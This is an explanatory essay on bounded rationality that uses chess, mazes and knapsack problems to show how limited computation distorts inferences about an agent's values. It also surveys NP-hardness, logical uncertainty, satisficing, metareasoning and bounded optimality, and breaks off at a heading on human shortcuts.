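# Having values and computing the best action under them: how to model and interpret agents who cannot find their own best choices

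## Values, planning and the gap between them

An agent is anything that chooses actions for their consequences, such as a person, a company, a robot or a program. Working out which action best serves its values takes computation, often more than the agent has. Its choices therefore depend both on what it values and on how far it got in working out what to do. Theories of choice usually leave out the second factor by assuming that an agent does whatever best serves its values, which lets an observer infer the values directly from the choices. Without that assumption, an observer who wants to infer an agent's values has to assume something about how far the agent got in its thinking.

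Chess shows this gap clearly. A player sees the whole board, knows the rules and knows that she wants to win. Nothing in the game is random or hidden, so each position has a definite result under best play by both sides (a win for White, a win for Black or a draw), called its minimax value. At least one of her moves must therefore keep the best result she can force, but outside simple positions she cannot compute which one. For most positions, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan write in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), that calculation is "hopelessly beyond the power" of people and chess programs. If she plays a move that turns a drawn position into a lost one, an observer who assumed the move was optimal would have to conclude that she wanted to lose.

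Such an observer would often be wrong. The best move in most chess positions is not known for certain, but programmers have solved every position with up to six pieces by working backwards from finished games. Anderson and colleagues looked up recorded moves in the resulting tables and counted a move as a blunder if it worsened the minimax value for the player who made it. They had 24.6 million positions from amateur internet games and 880,000 from tournaments between the world's strongest players, and even the strongest blundered at a non-trivial rate. The difficulty of the position predicted blunders better than the player's rating or the time available. In positions where only one move preserved the result, the blunder rate rose with the number of legal moves. Choosing moves at random would also produce this rise, so it does not prove that players searched for the best move and failed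 to find it, but a wish to lose would not explain it.

### Utility, policy, planner

A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is by the agent's own values. The chess player's might be 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. Where a task runs over many steps, researchers often score the steps instead, with a reward function R(s, a): a number for taking action a in state s. They usually set such tasks in a Markov decision process, a formal model that consists of states, actions and a rule for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. A policy, written π, is a rule saying what the agent does in each situation, or with what probability. The optimal policy π* is the one with the highest expected utility among all those physically open to the agent, computation being free:

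π* = argmax E[U | π], taken over every policy π physically open to the agent

"Physically open" is a generous standard, because it includes actions that the agent cannot identify as best. Howard-Snyder (1997), in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, observes that she cannot beat the former world champion Anatoly Karpov at chess, although some series of moves would defeat him and she is physically able to play every move in it. She lacks a way to pick the winning series out from the rest.

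Between the values and the policy stands the planner: whatever process turns an agent's values and beliefs into its policy, including all its shortcuts and errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write it as a function p that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so that π = p(R). An ideal planner returns the optimal policy for any R. A bounded agent is one whose time, memory or other computing resources limit which policies it can find, so its planner falls short of the ideal for at least some reward functions. Knowing one's own reward function is no protection. Even then, as Jacob, Gupta and Andreas note in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023), finding the best action is often intractable, meaning that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially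 with the size of the problem. (The NP-hard problems are the best-known family of this sort.)

### From behaviour back to values

An observer who sees behaviour b and wants to know the reward function behind it can apply Bayes' rule:

P(R | b) ∝ P(b | R) × P(R)

Here P(R) is how plausible the observer found each reward function beforehand, and P(b | R), the likelihood, is the probability that an agent with reward function R would behave as this one did. A reward function alone does not fix that probability. It puts numbers on steps or outcomes, and nothing follows about what anyone does until the observer adds a planner. If several planners are possible, the observer has to average over them:

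P(b | R) = Σ P(b | R, p) × P(p), summed over planners p

Armstrong and Mindermann write the likelihood in this form, with a complete policy in place of b, and point out that it is undefined without P(p), a prior over planners.

An invented example shows how much the observer's conclusion depends on that term. Suppose the observer is 99% sure that the chess player wants to win and 1% sure that she wants to lose, and she plays the only losing move in a drawn position. Under an ideal planner, a player who wants to win makes this move with probability 0, and one who wants to lose makes it with probability 1. The observer therefore becomes certain that she wants to lose, and would do so however small the prior probability of that goal, as long as it was above zero. Now suppose the move and the prior are the same, but the observer assumes that players who want to win blunder in such positions one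 time in five. Multiplying each prior by the probability of the move gives 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198 for wanting to win and 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 for wanting to lose, so the probability that she wants to win is 0.198 / 0.208, or about 95%.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, given assumptions about the planner. The robotics paper *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) summarises the usual version as recovering a reward function under which the behaviour is approximately optimal. Inverse planning uses Bayesian inference to infer an agent's goals. It simulates how an agent with each possible goal would plan and act, and the simulated planner can be bounded.

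The observer needs an error model, which describes how behaviour departs from the optimal policy. The most familiar is the Boltzmann model, which makes better actions exponentially more likely. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano regards the error model as "the main affair", because even a perfectly accurate prediction of what a person will do only allows a machine to imitate that person. To do better on the person's behalf, the machine also needs an error model to specify which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard.

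Observers are also limited in what they can compute. An observer who assumes that agents are optimal must work out the optimal plan for every goal the agent might have. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) calls this "deeply intractable" outside the simplest problems. An agent who plans only a little takes less computation to simulate. With G possible goals, T time steps and a planning budget of at most B search steps per time step, the computation is on the order of G × B × T, according to *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024). People can, to some extent, infer goals from failed plans early in life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite evidence that 18-month-old infants offer help to adults whose plans they have just watched fail, so the infants evidently do not mistake the failure for the goal.

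### Failure to compute and other bad choices

A choice can fall short of an agent's values, or seem to, without any failure to compute. The chess player can illustrate four other causes.

Her values may be unsettled. If she is torn between a safe draw and a beautiful, risky attack, she may have no ranking of the two, and then there is no best move for her to miss. Some philosophers hold that certain values are incommensurable, meaning they cannot be compared. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to representing human values by utility functions partly because they neglect this possibility. The definition of π* presupposes a utility function, so it does not apply to a player who is torn in this way.

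She may lack information. She can see the whole board, but perhaps she does not know that a draw would be enough to win the tournament. She could not learn this by thinking about the position for an hour, but the organiser could tell her in one sentence.

A chess player may have a bias, a systematic tendency in how she decides. An impatient player, for example, takes a pawn now even though she has worked out that waiting wins a rook, which she would prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann name time-inconsistency and loss aversion as two biases among hundreds. They separately mention limits of cognitive capacity that lead to forgetfulness, limited planning and false beliefs.

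Her hand may also slip, so that she chooses the right move but puts the piece on the wrong square. If the same position comes up many times, slips produce various wrong moves, whereas a bias or a search that stops too early tends to produce the same bad move each time.

Imagining the player with unlimited time and memory, and nothing else changed, helps to tell these explanations apart. A player who only failed to compute the best move would now find it. One who lacked a fact would still lack it, one whose hand slipped would still slip, and one who was torn might well stay torn. Biases are harder to place because some may be shortcuts that save a limited mind some work, and those ought to fade once computation is unlimited. Armstrong and Mindermann mention the idea that many biases could be computationally optimal in some range of environments, but they judge it extremely difficult to carry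 out in practice. It is also disputable whether impatience is a mistake or a real preference for having things sooner. An observer can seldom give a player unlimited time and memory, and a single bad move is compatible with all five explanations.

### Logical uncertainty

The player knows the rules and the arrangement of the pieces, which together imply the best move, but she is still uncertain which move it is. This is logical uncertainty: uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) contrasts two reasons for not knowing what a known computer program will output. The program's input may depend on a coin toss that nobody saw, or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, and the observer has not had time to work it out. Resolving the first uncertainty requires looking at the coin, but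 the second can be resolved by reasoning alone.

Standard probability theory allows uncertainty about a coin flip but not about a digit of π. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it is a truth of mathematics, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and anyone who obeys the law must be at least as sure of φ as that 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation. A perfect Bayesian reasoner is therefore certain about every digit of π. Knowing all the consequences of one's beliefs is called logical omniscience. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents smaller than the world they act in, gives an extreme example of an agent that lacks it. The agent knows the true physics and starting conditions of its universe but can infer what follows only very approximately.

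"This move holds the draw" is a claim of the same kind as φ. A perfect Bayesian gives it probability 0 or 1, and an expected utility calculated from such probabilities already contains the answer the player is looking for. Her actual confidence that the move holds, say 70%, violates the laws of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that assigns intermediate probabilities to mathematical claims and refines them as it runs. For instance, if the late digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to give about 10% probability to the claim that a given one is a 7. They call their account theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical, and the algorithm does not make decisions.

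### A standard of right action and a procedure for deciding

Moral philosophers have long argued over a version of the complaint that it is pointless to call an action best if nobody can work out which action that is. Act-utilitarianism holds that an act is right if no alternative has better consequences, and critics reply that nobody can add up the consequences of every act for everyone. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, answered that such critics fail to distinguish an account of what makes acts right from a procedure for making decisions.

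Bales (1973), in *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?*, a Polish version of the argument, allows that two of the critics' objections may defeat calculation as a procedure. The first is that someone who stops to weigh the merits of rescuing a drowning man has in effect decided against the rescue. The second is that calculating is also an act, so a strict calculator would first have to calculate whether to calculate, and so on without end. Neither objection refutes the claim that the act with the best consequences is the right one, because that claim is not about how to find the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick making the same point and compares it to investing, where total return is the criterion of a good investment but the best procedure may still be to buy an index fund.

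Howard-Snyder imagines playing chess against Karpov. If "ought" implies "can", and she cannot beat him, then it is false that she ought to. She argues that it is likewise false that people ought to produce the best available consequences, because they cannot do that either. A defender of consequentialism can reply that it asks only for the act that is in fact best, which she is able to perform whether or not she can identify it. This dispute is about obligation and does not affect the optimal policy, which is a standard for measuring policies and implies no blame for falling short. The planner is the procedure an agent uses to choose its actions. An agent who has never calculated a utility may still have a utility function, provided that its values settle how good each outcome is.

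### Two mazes

In an example adapted from Jacob and colleagues, an agent stands at the entrance of a maze. It has a complete map but must search it to find the exits. Going left leads to a blue exit worth 6 to the agent, and going right leads to an orange exit worth 10. Route length doesn't affect these values. If the agent stops searching before it has found an exit, it counts that exit as 0. There are two such mazes, which differ only in how many steps ahead the agent must search to find the orange exit.

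| | Search depth to find blue (worth 6) | Search depth to find orange (worth 10) | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze A | 1 | 2 | Goes right |
| Maze B | 1 | 5 | Goes left |

The optimal policy goes right in both mazes, since the orange exit is worth 10, the blue exit is worth 6, and walking has no penalty. An observer who assumes the agent plans ideally will infer from maze A that it values orange at least as much as blue, and from maze B that it values blue at least as much as orange. Both can be true only if the agent is indifferent between the exits, so the observer has to conclude either that it is or that its values changed between the mazes. Both conclusions are false, because the agent searches only three steps ahead. In maze A it compares 10 with 6 and goes right. In maze B its search doesn't reach the orange exit, so it compares 0 with 6 and goes left. It prefers the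 orange exit in maze B too, and its map shows where that exit is.

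## Why the best action can be out of reach

The agent in maze B missed the orange exit because it stopped searching two steps too soon. Searching further is a simple remedy if the work grows slowly with the size of the problem, but often the work grows very quickly. Someone deciding which of 10 items to pack has 1,024 possible selections, since each item is either in or out. With 50 items there are more than a quadrillion, and a computer checking a billion per second would need 13 days to check them all. With 100 items it would need about 40 trillion years.

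A problem with a long list of candidates can still be easy if there is a faster method than trying them all. A large maze has an enormous number of routes, but they run through the same junctions, so a program with a map can find a way through by working outwards from the entrance and visiting each junction once. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2021) point out in *The complexity of the consumer problem* that an exponential number of candidates shows only that trying them all is slow.

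Computer scientists ask how fast the number of steps needed to solve a problem must grow with the size of its input, n, even with the best method. By convention, they call a problem easy if some method solves every instance of it in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps, which would take a thousandth of a second on a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

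### Packing a knapsack

In the knapsack problem each item has a weight and a value, and the task is to find the most valuable selection whose total weight stays within a given capacity. Suppose the capacity is 10 and there are three items:

| Item | Weight | Value | Value per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |

A natural shortcut, the greedy algorithm, repeatedly takes the item with the best value per unit of weight among those that still fit. It takes A first, which leaves 4 units of capacity, too little for B or C, so it ends with a value of 9. The best selection is B and C, which together weigh exactly 10 and are worth 14.

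If the weights are prices and the capacity is a budget, the same problem describes a shopper with 10 to spend. She uses the shortcut and buys A. An observer who assumes that she chose optimally sees that she could have afforded B and C together, and infers that she values A at least as much as the pair. The inference is false, because she values A at 9 and the pair at 14. She knew every price and value and bought what she meant to buy, but her method of choosing fails on this problem.

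The problem is hard because she must take each item whole or not at all. If she could buy the three goods by the gram, the greedy algorithm would be optimal, and she would take all of A and four-fifths of B, for a value of 14.6. With three whole items, she can still try all eight selections, but with a hundred there are too many to try.

### What NP-hard means

The knapsack problem has a yes-or-no version, which asks whether some selection weighs at most 10 and is worth at least 14. Finding such a selection may take a long search, but anyone who sees B and C can confirm with two additions that the answer is yes. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has some evidence that a checker can verify in polynomial time. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method answers in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists expect that some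 problems in NP are not in P, so that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

Researchers compare the difficulty of problems by reduction, which uses a fast procedure to turn any instance of problem X into an instance of problem Y with the same answer. A fast method for Y would then also give a fast method for X, so Y is at least as hard as X. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) note in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems* that the yes-or-no knapsack problem is NP-complete and that finding the best selection is NP-hard. A polynomial method for either would give one for every problem in NP, including many for which people have sought such a method for decades without success.

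All hardness results of this kind assume that P ≠ NP. If P = NP, polynomial-time methods exist for all these problems, although the polynomials might be too large for the methods to be useful.

### The consumer's problem

A shopper who wants at most one of each item, and values each item the same whatever else she buys, faces the knapsack problem, so finding her best affordable bundle is NP-hard. Gilboa and colleagues prove hardness differently, for goods that work together. They start from COVER, an NP-complete problem. Given a list of needs, several sets of those needs and a number t, the task is to decide whether some t of the sets together include every need.

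Their recipe turns each set into a product that serves the needs in it. Every product costs 1, and the consumer's income is t. Let x_i be the number of units of product i that she buys, and let y_ij be 1 if product i serves need j and 0 if it does not. Her utility is

u = Π_j Σ_i y_ij x_i

To get u, we count the purchased units that serve each need and multiply the counts. The result is zero if any need is unserved, and otherwise a whole number of at least 1. She can therefore reach a utility of 1 exactly when some t of the sets cover all the needs, so a fast method for solving the consumer's problem would also solve COVER quickly. The difficulty remains even though this utility function has the smooth, well-behaved shape that economics textbooks assume.

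The result depends on how the problem describes the utility function. If a table listed the utility of every bundle, an agent could find the best one by reading down the table, but the table would be exponentially long. Gilboa and colleagues assume a formula instead, because they think people are more likely to work out what a bundle is worth from what its products do.

In one example, John spends a little over $3 every morning on a latte and a newspaper. He dislikes public transport, but tells his friend Mary that he cannot afford an extra $99 a month for a small car like hers. Mary replies that he could if he gave up the latte and the newspaper, and he buys the car. She has told him no new facts about cars, loans or coffee, but he had never compared having the car with having the latte and newspaper. An affordable bundle of goods that beats the current one can be hard to find but easy to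 recognise once somebody suggests it, like a solution to a problem in NP.

Being more careful would not reliably have led John to his best choice. Gilboa and colleagues observe that a consumer who handed her shopping to a computer program could avoid lapses of memory and self-control, but could not count on the program to solve NP-hard problems optimally.

### Planning with many variables or hidden information

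Planning over many steps can be as hard as the knapsack problem. Suppose an agent walks past the items one at a time and decides whether to pack each. This is a Markov decision process in which the state consists of the current item and the capacity left, and an optimal policy solves the knapsack problem. A planner can work backwards from the last item, filling in a table with one entry for each state. This is quick when there are few states, but adding one digit to the capacity makes the table ten times as long. The table also grows quickly with the number of interacting variables. A building with 30 switches, each on or off, has more than a billion states.

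Hidden information can make planning hard even with few states. Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, gave volunteers a light-bulb version of 3SAT, an NP-complete problem about logical formulas. Each bulb is connected to three switches and lights if at least one of them is in the position that bulb requires. A switch can control many bulbs, and the position that lights one may not light another. The volunteers had to decide whether any setting of the switches would light every bulb.

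This becomes a planning problem if a host picks one bulb and the agent, setting the switches one by one, wins if that bulb lights. An agent who knows which bulb was picked can win easily by putting one of that bulb's three switches in the required position. An agent who does not know can be certain of winning only with a setting that lights all the bulbs, so finding a plan that is sure to win means solving 3SAT. With 200 bulbs and 50 switches, the game has only about 20,000 states (which bulb the host picked, which switch comes next, and whether the bulb is already lit), but the agent who does not know the bulb has more than a quadrillion possible settings to choose from. Summarising earlier work, Franco and colleagues list planning, learning and many forms of reasoning among the everyday tasks that are computationally infeasible in general.

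### How people do on knapsack problems

These results concern idealised computers, and people may work differently. Murawski and Bossaerts gave 20 volunteers eight knapsack problems, each with 10 or 12 items, and allowed two attempts of up to four minutes at each problem. The screen showed the total weight and value of their selection, and more valuable selections earned more money. The volunteers found the best selection in 37.4% of attempts, ranging from 74.4% on the easiest problem to 2.7% on the hardest. Random search would have succeeded about 10% of the time.

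Most of the misses were narrow. The average submission was worth 97.4% of the best possible value, compared with 85.3% for a knapsack filled at random. Unusual tastes probably don't explain the misses, because the experimenters set the values and paid accordingly. Laziness is more plausible, since the missing 2.6% was worth only about ten cents an attempt, but the volunteers kept searching well after their selections had, on average, stopped improving.

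The success rate fell as the number of items rose and as Sahni-k rose. Sahni-k is the smallest number of items that someone must choose correctly before the greedy algorithm can complete the best selection. In the three-item example it is 1, because the greedy algorithm on its own ends with A, but once B is in the knapsack, it adds C, the only item that still fits. The volunteers tended to start greedily and then look for improvements. They seldom removed items they had put in early, so early mistakes often remained.

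Even the volunteers who found the best selection may not have known it was the best. Of those who found it on their first attempt at a problem, 31.2% failed on the second, and Murawski and Bossaerts conclude that participants were mostly unaware of having succeeded. This is weak evidence for "mostly", since more than two-thirds did repeat their success and the others could have forgotten a selection they had once been sure of. There is still a theoretical reason to expect doubt, because knowing that a selection is the best requires knowing that no higher value is reachable. Franco, Bossaerts and Murawski (2024), in *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*, explain that one example is enough to prove that a target value is reachable, whereas proving it unreachable means ruling out every selection.

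Sahni-k is based on the assumption that people start from the greedy algorithm. Franco and colleagues wanted measures of difficulty that do not depend on assuming a particular method. One such measure, instance complexity, applies to yes-or-no problems. For a knapsack, it is the gap between the target value and the best attainable value, divided by the total value of all the items. Despite the measure's name, a low score means a hard question. In the three-item example, the best attainable value is 14 and the total is 23. Asking whether a value of 13 is reachable therefore gives 1/23, or about 0.04, and asking about 5 gives 9/23, or about 0.39.

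The researchers tested the measure on 24 volunteers who solved light-bulb puzzles and 23 who judged whether a route through 20 cities could be shorter than a given length (the travelling salesperson problem). For comparison, they added data from an earlier knapsack experiment. Guessing would be right half the time in all three tasks.

| Puzzle | Size | Time limit | Correct answers | Variation in accuracy between instances explained by instance complexity |
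|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | 6 items | 25 seconds | 83% | 47% |
| Travelling salesperson | 20 cities | 40 seconds | 85% | 74% |
| Light bulbs (3SAT) | 5 variables | 110 seconds | 87% | 17% |

A second measure, typical-case complexity, can be calculated without solving the instance. It is high when the constraints make a random instance about as likely to have a solution as not. People made more mistakes on these instances in all three puzzles. In the two puzzles that let them choose their own pace, they also spent longer on these instances, but the extra time did not make up for the difficulty. Franco, Bossaerts and Murawski found the same effect on accuracy when 20 people each answered 56 knapsack questions in a brain scanner. Overall, 78% of the answers were correct.

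The evidence on how much value people lose is less consistent. Murawski and Bossaerts found that people obtained a larger share of the best possible value on the problems they solved less often. That correlation is based on eight problems, and a later experiment with six-item knapsacks found the reverse.

Mistakes are therefore more common on hard problems, as blunders were in the chess data. An observer who can estimate how hard a problem was has some idea of when to distrust the agent's choice.

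### Worst cases and typical cases

NP-hardness describes a problem's worst case. No polynomial-time method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem unless P = NP, but most instances can still be easy, and for knapsack problems they usually are. Da Silva, de Queiroz and Schouery (2026), in *Solving Hard Instances from Knapsack and Bounded Knapsack Problems*, report that COMBO, a program from 1999, solves most test instances in nearly linear time. Its slowest step is often sorting the items.

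The exceptions tend to be artificial. In 2022 other researchers published 3,240 instances designed to be hard, each with 400 to 1,200 items, and 263 of them remained unsolved after two hours. All 263 had a capacity of ten billion. The researchers had made the items so similar in value per weight that a huge number of selections were almost equally good. Da Silva and colleagues have since built a solver that beats COMBO on difficult collections of instances, often by several orders of magnitude.

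In *Phase transition in the knapsack problem*, Yadav, Sardina and colleagues (2018) call worst-case analysis "too conservative" and map where the hard random instances lie. They generated yes-or-no knapsack questions with 20 to 50 items and timed a general-purpose solver on them. The solver took longest where a solution was about as likely as not. Questions were easier when the capacity was generous and the target value low, because almost any sensible selection would do, or when the capacity was small and the target high, because the answer was clearly no. The hardest questions had a capacity of 40 to 52% of the items' total weight and a target of 52 to 68% of their total value. A second solver that works differently also had difficulty in this region, and people's average solving time peaked near it.

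This is only partly reassuring for someone who wants the best bundle. Each time she improves her selection, she faces a new yes-or-no question about whether she can do better. As she approaches the best bundle, the gap between her target and what is attainable shrinks, and a question with a small gap is hard by the instance-complexity measure, whereas someone content with a decent bundle can stop while the questions are still easy.

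Gilboa and colleagues accept that some consumers face easy problems. A graduate student living on $25,000 a year has few bundles to compare after paying for housing and food, and she may well choose as the textbook describes. When she becomes an assistant professor, her tastes may hardly change, but she can afford more bundles than she can imagine.

They also consider the objection that each consumer has only one utility function, which may be easy to maximise. Someone who cares about a single good, for example, just buys as much of it as possible, and evolution might have given people shortcuts suited to their own utility functions. They reply that a consumer's utility function depends on what each product does, so it changes whenever new products appear, and no shortcut can be tailored to it in advance. This shows that consumers keep meeting new problems, but not that those problems are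 hard. The experiments used instances drawn at random from artificial distributions or chosen to differ in difficulty, so they do not show how often people meet hard instances outside the laboratory.

### When nearly best is good enough

An agent may not need the best action if it can get close, and for knapsacks it can do so with little computation. It adds items in order of value per weight until one does not fit, then keeps either the items packed so far or that one item alone, whichever is worth more. Together, the packed items and the one that did not fit exceed the knapsack's capacity and have the highest value per weight available, so they are worth at least as much as the best selection. The more valuable of the two options is therefore worth at least half the best, assuming that every item fits on its own. In the three-item example, this method gives A, worth 9 out of 14. An agent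 can also get within any chosen margin of the best, say 1%, by rounding the values to coarser units, which leaves a table small enough to fill in polynomial time.

Other problems can be approximated only up to a limit. In the light-bulb puzzle, setting the switches at random lights seven-eighths of the bulbs on average, because a bulb stays dark only if all three of its switches are wrong. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed fraction above seven-eighths, even on puzzles where some setting lights every bulb.

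Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2015) note in *Consumer Choice as Constrained Imitation* that settling for an "almost optimal" choice does not make the general consumer problem easier. The reduction from COVER produces instances in which every bundle has a utility of either 0 or at least 1. A method that guaranteed even 1% of the best attainable utility would have to find a bundle with positive utility whenever one existed, and so would solve COVER. These instances are extreme, however. They correspond to a shopper who gets nothing from a phone that lacks one of six features, whereas most real shoppers would get some value from the other five.

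Approximation helps an agent more than it helps an observer trying to infer the agent's values. Murawski and Bossaerts' volunteers obtained 97.4% of the available value, but in 62.6% of attempts they missed a better selection. Each time, an observer who assumed optimality would have wrongly concluded that the chosen selection was worth at least as much as the better one. The shortfall in those attempts averaged about 4% of the best value, which may not matter to an observer who wants only a rough idea of what people value. But for the shopper who bought A, the shortfall was 5 out of 14, more than a third.

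## What an agent with limited computation should do

A shopper who cannot find the best bundle still has to buy something, and a chess player still has to move before time runs out. Telling them to choose the best action doesn't help, so they need a standard that takes their limits into account.

### Stopping at good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon proposed that such an agent look for a good enough option instead of the best one. The agent sets an aspiration level, the least it will settle for, then examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches that level. Simon later called this satisficing. With an aspiration level of 9, the shopper with 10 to spend would stop at A. With a level of 12, she would keep looking until she found B and C together, worth 14. With a level of 15, she would never succeed, because nothing she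 can afford is worth that much. Simon therefore suggested that aspiration levels fall when satisfactory options are hard to find and rise when they are easy to find.

Satisficing saves work because the agent does not have to compare its choice with every alternative. Simon estimated that a middle-game chess position can develop in about 10²⁴ ways over the next eight moves by each side. He looked only for a move that led to a clearly won position, then checked the opponent's replies to it. In the two positions he tried, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play. The method depends on the player being able to recognise enough of the won positions as won.

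Setting the aspiration level well can take calculation. Suppose someone selling a house gets one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and must sell by the third day. On the third day she has to take the offer she gets, which is $15,000 on average, so on the second day she should accept anything above $15,000. If she follows that rule, she can expect $16,250 by turning down the first offer, so that should be her minimum on the first day. Simon derives the general rule that the best acceptance price is what the seller can expect to get if she turns today's offers down. To apply it she needs the probabilities of all future offers, which real sellers seldom have. Simon expects them to start with a high acceptance price and adjust it as they see what people offer.

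The computer scientist Eric Horvitz, in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), objected that satisficing can leave an agent with far less utility than a more careful analysis would give it, especially when the stakes are high. Simon's paper defends satisficing on the ground that an agent generally does not know how much effort further search would take and how much it would gain. If it did, one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence.

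### Thinking as an action

Sometimes an agent does have a rough idea of what more thinking will cost and gain. It can then treat thinking as one more action and ask whether it is worth taking. This is metareasoning, or reasoning about what to think about and when to stop. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea to two authors working independently in 1968, J. E. Matheson and the mathematician I. J. Good, who wanted to use it to control search in chess. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later gave it a standard form. For a single computation c, after which the agent acts,

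value of c = E[utility of the action chosen after c] − E[utility of the action chosen now] − cost of c

The agent does not know in advance what c will turn up, so the first term averages over the possible results.

Suppose the chess player has a safe move that draws, scoring 0.5, and a sacrifice that she thinks has a 40% chance of winning and otherwise loses. If she moves now, she plays safe and gets 0.5. If she first analyses the sacrifice and learns whether it wins, she can play it when it does and take the draw when it doesn't, so her expected score is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, a gain of 0.2. If the time she uses lowers her expected score by 0.05 through later blunders, the analysis has a net value of 0.15 and she should do it. If she is short of time and the reduction is 0.25, the net value is −0.05 and she should play the safe move at once, even though the sacrifice may be winning.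 Analysing a third move that can only draw or lose is not worth any time, since she already has a draw.

Looking only one computation ahead can mislead her. Suppose the opponent has two possible defences, each with an independent even chance of refuting the sacrifice, so the sacrifice wins with probability ¼. Each check of a defence reduces her net score by 0.05. If she checks one defence and finds that it doesn't refute the sacrifice, the sacrifice has a 50% chance of winning and is worth 0.5, no more than the safe move, so a single check cannot improve her choice. But if she is prepared to check both, she finds a win one time in four and otherwise plays the safe move, which raises her expected score from 0.5 to 0.625. The checks take away 0.075 on average, because half the time she can stop after the first. She therefore gains 0.05 overall by thinking, but would not start if she considered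 only the value of a single check.

Hay and colleagues prove that this one-step rule can err only by stopping too early, since whenever it recommends another computation, so does the optimal policy. They also prove that the optimal policy can have no upper limit on the number of computations. In their example, one option succeeds half the time, and the other succeeds either a third or two-thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent can simulate the second option. If one simulation succeeds and the next fails, the agent's beliefs return to where they started, so if simulating was worth the cost at the start, it still is. The agent may sometimes spend more on deciding than the decision was worth, although on average the cost cannot exceed the value of perfect information.

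The one-step rule can still be useful. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used it in a program for the board game Othello that chose each search step by its estimated utility. The program soundly beat a standard search method while examining significantly fewer positions, even though both evaluated positions in the same way.

### Choosing the program

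Good used "type II rationality" to mean maximising expected utility while taking into account the time and effort spent deliberating. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, interpret this as choosing the best possible deliberation for each decision, which they think is usually infeasible. Suppose the chess player has three minutes for a move. Ideally, she would examine only the lines that lead her to the best move she could find in that time. But working out which lines those are also takes time, and is often harder than choosing the move.

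They propose to judge the agent's whole program instead. An agent has the property of bounded optimality if it runs

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over every program l that the machine M can run

Here V is the expected utility of running program l on machine M, given a probability distribution over the environments E. It includes whatever happens while the program is still computing. Bounded optimality allows only policies that some program on M can produce in time, whereas π* can be any policy physically open to the agent.

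A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game would eventually find a perfect move, but it would lose on time. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs (the number has about 20 million digits), so at least one of them must score best under tournament conditions. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, says he wanted a definition that was certain to have a solution. A solution can exist without anyone being able to find it, and Russell and Subramanian were "not yet ready to announce" the best chess program.

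They do find the best program for a much simpler machine, which runs ready-made decision rules one after another and, when a deadline arrives, acts on the best answer it has so far. In their example, the quick rule takes 2 seconds and has quality 0.2, the medium rule takes 5 seconds and has quality 0.5, and the slow rule takes 7 seconds and has quality 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the first 10 seconds. The utility is the quality of the answer the machine acts on, or 0 if it has no answer.

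| Program | Answers ready after | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 seconds | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Quick, then medium | 2 and 7 seconds | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Quick, then slow | 2 and 9 seconds | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.21 |

The highest value is 0.25, and a program can reach it without running the most accurate rule. If the deadline comes after 8 seconds, such a program gives a worse answer than the machine could have given. It is still the right program, because nobody knew in advance when the deadline would come. If the deadline always came at 10 seconds, the best program would run the slow rule alone.

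Russell and Subramanian applied the same method to a simulated mail sorter that has to read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrives. At the most productive arrival rate, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra hardware. They accept that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve when there are many more programs to choose from, and offer a weaker standard. A program meets this standard if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as any rival on the original machine, once the environments are complex enough.

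An agent that doesn't know its deadline can run the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on, in turn. If it is interrupted just before the 8-second program finishes, almost 15 seconds have passed and its best answer is from the 4-second program. On a machine four times as fast, this method therefore does at least as well as the best program for the actual deadline would on the original machine.

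### Human shortcuts

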